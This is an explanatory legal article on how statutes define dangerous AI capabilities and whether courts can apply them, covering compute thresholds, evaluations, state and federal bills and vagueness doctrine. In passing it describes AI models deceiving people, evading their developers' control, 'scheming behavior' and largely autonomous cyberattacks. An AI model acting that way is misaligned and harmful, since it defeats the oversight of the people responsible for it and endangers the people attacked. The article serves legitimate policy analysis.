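# Writing statutory definitions of dangerous AI model capabilities that courts can apply

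## What must a court be able to do with a capability definition?

A capability definition is legal wording that makes a duty, ban or penalty depend on what an AI model can do when competent people prompt and equip it, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. For instance, a law might forbid a company from releasing a model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent, or require extra security around a model that can break into computer networks unaided. If the developer and the government disagree about whether a particular model has the capability, a court has to decide.

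A statute's definitions determine its scope, so a rule about "covered models" applies only to the models that another clause defines as covered. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argued that a legislature should build a law on a term only if it can define that term well. Schuett concluded that "artificial intelligence" does not qualify because the usual definitions include harmless game-playing programs and rely on disputed ideas of intelligence, and proposed that legislatures instead name the things that create the risk, including specific capabilities.

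A legislature can define a capability in a statute or authorise an agency to define it by regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the research organisation LawAI, describes the tradeoff. Agencies employ specialists and can revise their text faster than Congress can amend a law, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and can be challenged on fewer grounds. Many schemes use both. The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act, for example, defines "small electric motor", but the definition does not settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy set a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and the manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. Definitions of AI model capabilities are at least as open to this kind of dispute.

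### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that brings a model or a company under a legal rule. The most common one in current AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as Sexton (2026) explains in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* Heim and Koessler (2024) show in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is easy to calculate by multiplying a chip's speed by the running time and the number of chips. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a run of 10²⁶ would need about 530,000 of those chips for a week. A developer can make the estimate before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it.

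Company size is an even simpler trigger, because an accountant could settle most disputes about revenue. Under SB 53, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, in which they set their own capability thresholds and safeguards. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while the bill was in progress, according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis.

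There was a capability trigger in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its main definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make chemical or biological weapons. The order also set a stopgap threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed technical conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts the stopgap, which developers could check against their own records, with the main definition, which called for subjective judgements about a model.

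Conduct and harm are the older triggers, and neither requires anyone to measure a model. Conduct is the trigger in the Take It Down Act, Sexton's example, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did, and the quality of the software hardly matters. Harm is the trigger in an ordinary tort suit, where an injured person sues for compensation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that people harmed by AI systems can already sue, but that a harm is often hard to trace to a design choice because developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. A tort suit also comes too late for the dangers that lawmakers most want to prevent, which is the main argument for a capability trigger.

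### How anyone finds out what a model can do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In cybersecurity it may be a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden string. It may also be a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model attacks step by step. The tester chooses the tasks, the time allowed and the tools, and the result depends heavily on those choices.

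Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after their release, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that ask the model to break a problem into parts. They give it a command line or internet access, take the best of several answers, or place it inside an agent scaffold, which is software that lets it act, look at the result and try again. Research that AISI cites estimates that such methods improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little to bring it out.

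Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. An uplift study compares a group given the model with a group given a baseline, such as ordinary internet access. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and hard to measure until researchers fix a threat model, which states who is trying to do what with which resources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the point of comparison. If a statute used "uplift" without specifying those four things, the judge would have to decide them.

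Timing also complicates the use of a capability definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's lawmakers, compares triggers by when they can be determined. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can obtain evaluation results only once the model exists, and it learns the model's effect on the public only after release. New abilities sometimes emerge in training without warning, so a developer cannot reliably predict what a planned model will do. A capability definition is therefore a poor basis for rules about how to train a model, though it can still be used in rules about release.

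Even "after training" can refer to more than one point in time. AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it reported in May 2026 that a newer version had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, including one that no model had finished before.

### Where the wording meets a judge

If a statute made it a crime for companies to release a model with a named capability, that capability would be an element of the offence, and the prosecution would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, normally to a jury of laypeople. The prosecution would usually also have to prove scienter, the state of mind the offence requires, for example that the company knew what its model could do. Testimony from a defence expert whose tests showed a lower level of capability might be enough for an acquittal.

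The government has a lower burden of proof in a civil penalty suit than in a criminal prosecution. A state attorney general seeking a fine, for example, has to show only that the model more likely than not had the capability. Test results that are too weak for a conviction could therefore be enough for a civil penalty.

In a challenge to an agency order, officials have already decided that the model falls within the definition, and the company asks a court to set that decision aside. The judge usually reviews the agency's record instead of trying the facts afresh, and asks whether the agency understood the statute and reasoned sensibly from its evidence. The electric motor case was similar, but it challenged a general rule instead of an order about one product. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department's reading under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned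 in 2024. A judge today would be more likely to have to choose between the two readings.

A judge can grant a preliminary injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before any trial. The government might seek one to hold back a release, or a developer to block enforcement of the law. The judge has to predict who will win the case, perhaps while the evaluations are still running. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, this early ruling may be the only one with any practical effect, because a developer cannot recall the model after release.

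### Four demands on the wording

For a definition to work in all of these proceedings, a developer must first be able to tell beforehand whether the law covers its model. Schuett traces this requirement to the European principle of legal certainty and to the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law is void if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. A definition based on training compute meets the requirement easily. A capability definition can meet it only in a weaker form, because the developer can test the model only after paying for the training run. A fair requirement is that a developer who tests competently should know before release whether the law covers its model.

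A judge or jury must also be able to decide from evidence whether a model meets the definition. Schuett gives the Turing test as an example of a bad legal standard, because a court could not run one each time it had to decide whether a system was AI. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a definition match something observable or documented, so that courts can apply it without deep technical expertise. US law, for example, limits lead in any accessible part of a children's product to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares a threshold on a model's test scores to this rule. The parallel is imperfect because a model's measured capability, unlike a toy's lead content, rises with the tester's effort.

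A court applying a capability definition would also need one unambiguous answer. The laboratory uplift researchers say that nobody currently uses studies like theirs for "go/no-go" decisions that require one.

The definition must also survive technical change. LawAI warned in 2025 that any numerical threshold will become obsolete, and that compute thresholds are especially vulnerable to this. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and a model can gain ability by using more compute while it answers. Wording based on capability lasts longer, because breaking into a power company's network means the same thing whatever software does it. A definition tied to a particular test lacks this advantage. The best models of spring 2026 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber exercises,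 so AISI could not tell where their limit lay.

Finally, the definition should be hard to evade. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which serves the law's purpose. Capability definitions lack this property. If coverage depends on the developer's own test results, a company can stay outside the law by ending its tests early, without being dishonest.

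These demands conflict. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability tracks risk better than compute does but is much harder to measure. They propose using compute as a first filter, then capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. This division is still sensible, but part of the case for it has weakened since 2024. They would count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that progress now comes increasingly from what developers do after the main run and from compute used while the model is in use, and this count would miss both.

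### A sample clause

A legislator might draft a short clause covering "a model capable of causing serious harm through cyberattack". No legislature has enacted that exact wording. The clause is readable and describes a real danger, and most people would say they understood it.

The first problem is that "capable" doesn't specify what tools or budget the model has. AISI limits how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, its agents can use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that one recent model could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when the limit was 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the same model could complete tasks that take about 4 hours. The clause also doesn't specify whether "a model" means the bare model or the model inside an agent scaffold, or whether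 a model still counts as capable if its safeguards make it refuse. Executive Order 14110 expressly provided that safeguards did not take a model outside its definition.

A court would also have to decide whose use the clause covers, because a professional intruder may carry out a successful attack with a model that would be useless to a teenager. The user's budget matters too. In another AISI study, increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The word "causing" raises a related problem. If a person picks the target and the model writes the code, a lawyer could argue that the person caused the harm, or that other tools would have worked as well.

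"Serious harm" has no standard measure. It could mean deaths, a sum of money, or a hospital offline for a day, and juries in different states could set very different thresholds. "Cyberattack" seems more precise but is also hard to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it in its glossary as a malicious attempt to gain access to a system, network or device. On a strict reading, that excludes an attack that only floods a website with traffic until it fails. It also excludes a security firm that breaks into a client's network with permission, because the firm isn't malicious, even though it uses the same ability.

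The clause gives no probability either. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Whether 3 in 10 makes a model "capable" depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At GPT-5.5's rate, the chance over five attempts is about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices the first may block the rest. AISI's simulated networks were also small and had no active defences, and the attacker started with access, so the scores are weak evidence about what either model could do to a well-guarded company.

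## How do current laws and bills define dangerous capabilities?

Since 2023, American lawmakers have referred to capabilities in AI measures, but most have stopped using them to decide whom the law covers. The state statutes enacted since 2025 select companies by training compute and revenue, and mention capabilities only to describe what those companies must assess and disclose. The main exception is a federal bill from September 2026 that would prohibit any system with at least one of six listed traits.

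### Executive Order 14110

The order's main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" combined technical features with dangerous abilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, have "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and be useful in many contexts. It also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and evading human control through deception. The words "such as by" introduced these examples, so a model could also qualify through a danger that the order did not name.

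A model also qualified if someone could "easily" modify it to perform at that level. This mattered because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training can undo the refusals. But the order did not define "easily," and a change that takes a specialist an afternoon might be beyond most users. The parameter floor also excluded small models, however dangerous they were.

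The reporting duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so a company would have had to apply the capability test to a model that did not exist yet. The stopgap threshold of 10²⁶ operations avoided this problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the stopgap was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Department of Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, also based on 10²⁶ operations, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order. The capability wording was therefore never used in practice to decide which companies had to report.

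### The drafts of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, defined both the "covered models" it applied to and the "hazardous capabilities" their developers had to guard against. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Developers who could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability would have been exempt from most of the bill's duties.

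This was a good definition of the danger, since it measured what the model added and assumed serious elicitation, but it was hard to apply. A court would have needed to know how difficult the attack was without the model, and for whom. Later drafts replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", meaning listed harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". If harm had already happened, courts could then examine an actual event. But developers still had to take reasonable care beforehand, which would have required someone to estimate what the model could do, and the bill no longer had a term for that ability.

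The definition of "covered model" also changed. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The second test was meant to keep up with better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold each year, a developer could match the 2024 standard with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, and the bill would still have covered that model.

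The test made it less certain which models the bill covered, because the bill did not name the benchmarks or say how to combine them if a model did well on some and badly on others. The comparison model was also largely hypothetical, because few if any models released in 2024 had used that much compute. And the test would have covered cheaper models each year, including those of universities and small companies, even if the dangers of a 2024-level model had by then turned out to be modest.

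After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost floor. A model now had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, at average cloud prices when training started. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the performance test had widened the definition, since a model could qualify on either performance or compute alone, and that the cost floor narrowed it. The floor made no immediate difference, because a run of 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. But if the price of compute halved every two years, a run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and a developer could use almost four times as much compute before the law applied.

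The cost floor would have protected small developers, and courts could have used invoices to check whether a model met it. But it also left the bill with no way to cover a cheap but highly capable model. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

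### The state laws as enacted

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and replaced training cost with company revenue. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a $100 million training cost floor and a ban on releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended Act omits the release ban, the part that would have required a court to judge a model's dangerousness directly.

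Illinois followed with SB 315, which applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 is similar.

Capability appears in these laws mainly through the term "catastrophic risk". In the Illinois wording, which closely tracks California's, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things:

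- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The numbers are more precise than the concept because they describe the size of a possible future incident, not the model, so someone still has to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to one. The single-incident rule also leaves out some large harms. If criminals used a model for 100 unrelated thefts of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

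The definition also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere. This requires the same comparison that made "hazardous capability" hard to apply. A biology textbook may contain every fact in a model's answer, but the model can also find the user's mistake and suggest a fix. A case could depend on whether the court treats that help as "expert-level assistance" or as publicly accessible information.

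These laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so each company writes the detailed capability definitions itself. They do not forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous.

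A court could still have to consider what a model can do, because the laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the attorney general's experts find that it can. The court would have to resolve that disagreement to decide whether the statement was false. California exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so a case there might depend on how well the developer tested its model.

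The whistleblower rules set a lower standard. Illinois protects an employee who discloses information that the employee reasonably believes shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the employee turns out to be wrong about the model.

### Does a fine-tuned model inherit its base model's compute?

Developers often build a new model by training an existing one further, so a compute threshold needs a rule about which computing counts. SB 53 counts the computing used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

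The rule is clear when one company does all the training. If it trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model, which it would not be if only the main training run counted.

SB 53 is less clear when a second company downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends another 10²³ on fine-tuning. The phrase "original training run" is not limited to training by the same company, which suggests that the new model inherits the full 2 × 10²⁶. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The second company has used about a two-thousandth of the total.

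On the most natural reading, the fine-tuned model is a frontier model but the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer. This spares small companies from duties meant for large ones. But someone could remove a model's refusals with a small amount of training and have no duties under the Act, although the altered model may be more dangerous than the original. An attorney general might argue that the first developer's compute counts as the company's because the company built on the model, but the words "has used" make that argument difficult.

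The final draft of SB 1047 dealt with this more directly by treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, and its counting rule doesn't mention distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one. New York's June 2025 text expressly covered some distilled models.

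### Four ways to write "cyberattack"

Small differences in wording greatly change which cyberattacks the definitions cover. The California and Illinois definitions require the model itself to engage in the attack with no meaningful human oversight. This test is narrow because a criminal who directs a model step by step is overseeing it.

A real case shows how hard it can be to judge whether human oversight is "meaningful". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. If those interventions were "meaningful", an attack of this kind would fall outside the cyberattack limb even if it caused $1 billion in damage. Akerman lists "meaningful human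 oversight" among the terms the Illinois law leaves undefined.

Michigan's HB 4668, a bill introduced in 2025, avoids the problem by including cyberattacks "assisted by" a model. Those words clearly cover the campaign that Anthropic described. They could also cover an attack in which the model only translated a fraudulent email or corrected a few lines of code, because they set no minimum for how much the model must do. Under the California wording, a court has to measure how much the people did.

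SB 1047's final draft fell between the two. It referred to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" attacks on critical infrastructure. That would have covered an attack by a human who followed the model's plan, but not one by a human who used the model for minor help. A court could check the conversation logs for precise instructions, which is easier than judging whether a person's supervision was meaningful.

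Connecticut's law includes an authorization element, so an act counts as an attack only if it is done without permission. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly punishes access to a computer "without authorization". The requirement helps to separate criminals from security firms that have a client's permission. But authorization depends on the network's owner, and a model may use the same technique with or without it. In a laboratory test, the model always has permission. The element therefore works well after an attack, when a court can ask whether the owner agreed, but adds little when assessing beforehand what a model could do.

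### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, using capability itself as the trigger. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Much like Executive Order 14110, it included systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. A system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

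The Sanders bill introduced on 23 September seems narrower than the earlier version. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports a system that "exceeds" human ability. The earlier test also included the word "match", so a system that was only as good as people at many tasks would have met it. Neither version specifies which people a court should compare the system with, although a model might outperform the average adult in most fields and the leading expert in very few.

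The other part of the definition now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. No one can directly test whether a model could do either, so prosecutors would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking or deceiving people, and experts would disagree about whether those abilities are enough for a plan to succeed.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A November 2026 article in *Reason* magazine reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed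 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Some of these traits are common. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, and a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A developer could argue that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence in that particular system, which would exclude the poker program. Prosecutors could answer that Congress already made that judgement when it listed the trait. The outcome would affect nearly every case, because the developer's reading requires proof about the future of a technology, not just proof that the trait is present.

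Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies already sell. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason accepts that whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but argues that "automate" has no such qualifier.

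Automating "the process" of research might mean taking over all of it, and a model that writes most of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments has automated only part. METR's estimate also covers a whole company, including its staff and computers, so a court would still have to decide how much of the gain came from one model's capacity. Even so, the sponsors' statement would be awkward for a prosecutor who wanted to argue for a narrow reading, and a developer could hardly feel safe relying on that reading.

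The penalties make the ambiguity more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the September summary also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known and substantial risk, so published test results showing that a model can hack into computers could be strong evidence against its developer. The ban also covers people who "possess" a system they did not build, such as a researcher who downloads an open-weight model.

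The bill also has a compute threshold. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the state threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Roll Call reports that Casar described the precursor traits as banned. If the two descriptions conflict, a court would follow the text of the bill.

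### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses many terms for capabilities, but none of them determines which systems it covers. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, the Act would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

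The bill uses terms such as "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" to describe what the program should investigate. Each developer would receive a formal report on its system, but the bill sets no score that a system must achieve. A developer that had cooperated with the testing could deploy its model even if the results were alarming. A court enforcing the bill would need to know how much compute the developer had used and whether it had taken part in the testing, and could leave questions about scheming to the department.

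S. 2938 is also clearer than SB 53 about fine-tuning. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so it could cover a company that didn't train the base model. Parties would still dispute what counts as substantial.

Updating the threshold would be slow. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. In California, the Department of Technology similarly recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Both arrangements keep control with elected lawmakers, but risk leaving a threshold in force long after it has stopped identifying the most capable models.

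### Federal law and the state definitions

Congress could replace the state definitions with a national one, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 criticised the growing "patchwork" of state laws and directed federal agencies to work toward overriding them. Illinois prepared for a federal law by allowing its emergency management agency to recognise federal standards as "substantially equivalent" to its own. Those standards must treat catastrophic risk in a similar way and require equivalent incident reports and independent audits. Once they are recognised, a developer complies with the Illinois law by meeting them and violates it by breaking them. The state could therefore enforce a capability definition written by Congress or a federal agency.

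The table compares the main measures. "Who decides" means whoever would first have to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, then any court that decides the question later.

| Measure | Trigger | Capability words | Who decides | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Main definition: dangerous performance; stopgap: more than 10²⁶ operations | "High levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious security risk | Company under the main definition; Commerce was to set technical conditions | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
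| California SB 1047, final draft | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | "Critical harm" that a model caused or materially enabled | Developer, then a court | For the most serious violations, up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties also need $500 million revenue | "Catastrophic risk"; thresholds in the company's framework | Developer; a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
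| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Close to California's | Developer; a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Close to California's | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance; a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
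| S. 5493 | Superintelligence or any one of six precursor traits; separate pause at 10²⁵ operations | "Could lead to" superintelligence; "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | New federal department; a jury in a prosecution | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced September 2026 |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Loss-of-control scenario"; "scheming behavior" | Energy Department, for its reports only | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; in committee |

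## When is a capability definition too vague to enforce?

A developer prosecuted under S. 5493 would almost certainly argue that the law is void for vagueness. US courts have long held that a law violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it more or less as they please. Judges tolerate some imprecision, but they also consider how severe the penalty is and whether the law restricts speech, so a phrase that is acceptable in a reporting statute may be unconstitutional in a criminal ban.

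### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Courts still take their framework for judging vagueness from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village's ordinance required shops to get a licence before selling any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, which sold records and jewellery as well as pipes and rolling papers, sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it.

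The Court used two tests. A law gives fair notice if a person of ordinary intelligence has a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It guards against arbitrary enforcement if its standards are explicit enough that police officers, judges and juries do not have to settle basic policy questions for themselves, case by case.

How strictly a court applies the vagueness tests depends on the kind of law. Economic regulation gets more latitude because courts expect businesses to read the rules before acting and to ask the regulator when they are unsure. Civil laws get more latitude than criminal ones. A scienter requirement can make up for some vagueness, mainly on the question of notice. The most important factor is whether the law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech, which makes the tests stricter. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these factors "blunt categorizations",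 and S. 5493 shows why. It regulates some of the best-advised companies in the world, which points to a lenient test, but threatens individuals with 20 years in prison, which points to a strict one.

A court may test a law for vagueness as if it were criminal even when the law carries only civil penalties. The ordinance in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* carried only civil fines of $10 to $500, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal", and the Supreme Court was willing to apply the stricter test for criminal laws because of the ordinance's stigmatizing effect. A developer facing a $1 million civil penalty under SB 53 could ask for the same treatment.

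The shop lost even under the stricter test. The Court read "designed for use" to cover at least those items that people mainly use with illegal drugs because of features the manufacturer gave them. It also rejected the complaint that the village had not explained what a "roach clip" was, since the term had a clear meaning in the trade and the shop could easily have looked it up. Some AI terms, such as "fine-tuning", would pass on the same ground, but "expert-level assistance" probably would not, because the industry has no settled meaning for it.

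"Designed for use" is also easier to apply than a capability definition because it depends on an item's principal use. The Court said that the ordinance clearly did not cover ordinary pipes, although people can smoke cannabis in them. A general-purpose AI model resembles an ordinary pipe, since most people use it for harmless work. A capability definition still covers the model because of something it could do, so it lacks the reliance on principal use that made the village's wording clear.

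### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A company can bring a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down the whole law, or an as-applied challenge, which asks the court only to stop the government from using the law against that company. Facial challenges are harder to win. Under *Hoffman Estates*, if a law does not restrict protected conduct such as speech, the challenger must show that it is vague in every application. A challenger whose own conduct is clearly covered cannot object that the law might be unclear for others. The lower court had worried about a shop that displayed paper clips next to *Rolling Stone* magazine, but the Supreme Court declined to decide that case before the village of Hoffman Estates had prosecuted anyone for it.

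Someone whose conduct a law clearly covers generally cannot challenge it as vague in how it applies to others. This rule would defeat many challenges to a capability definition. Suppose a statute prohibits the release of any model that can break into company networks unaided, and a developer's model has already done so several times outside the laboratory. That developer could not argue that the definition is vague because a weaker model, which succeeds in one test out of ten, is hard to classify. The weaker model's developer would have a much better argument, but winning might protect only that company.

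The U.S. Supreme Court made vagueness challenges easier in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which held that a vague provision does not survive merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. The Court relied partly on a 1921 decision striking down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities. Charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would clearly have been unreasonable, but the ban was still void because it gave courts no way to judge ordinary prices. Since *Johnson*, the government cannot save a vague capability definition just by pointing to one model that is obviously dangerous.

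### Johnson, Dimaya and Davis

*Johnson* is the most important precedent for capability definitions because it concerned a law about risk. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal gun possession if the defendant has three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The law's residual clause defined that term to include any felony involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that Samuel Johnson's conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted as a violent felony.

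Under earlier decisions, a judge applying the clause could not consider what the defendant had actually done. The judge had to imagine how the "ordinary case" of the crime would unfold and then decide whether the risk was serious enough. When the Court considered attempted burglary in 2007, the majority imagined a homeowner giving chase and a violent struggle. The dissent imagined the occupant shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. The clause gave no reliable way to choose between these accounts, and it did not specify how much risk was required. The Court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause void.

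The Court also treated the difficulty of applying the clause as evidence that it was vague. *Johnson* was its fifth case about the clause in eight years, and each earlier case had needed a new test. Lower courts disagreed about which crimes the clause covered, as they do even with clear laws, but they also disagreed about what question they were supposed to answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a different statute in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, faced deportation for two burglary convictions under a definition that covered any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force. Deportation is a civil proceeding, but four justices applied the criminal standard because the consequences are so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, questioned why civil laws, such as one that takes away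 a person's business licence, should get a more lenient test at all. His view has not become the rule, but it would help a company that lost its charter under S. 5493.

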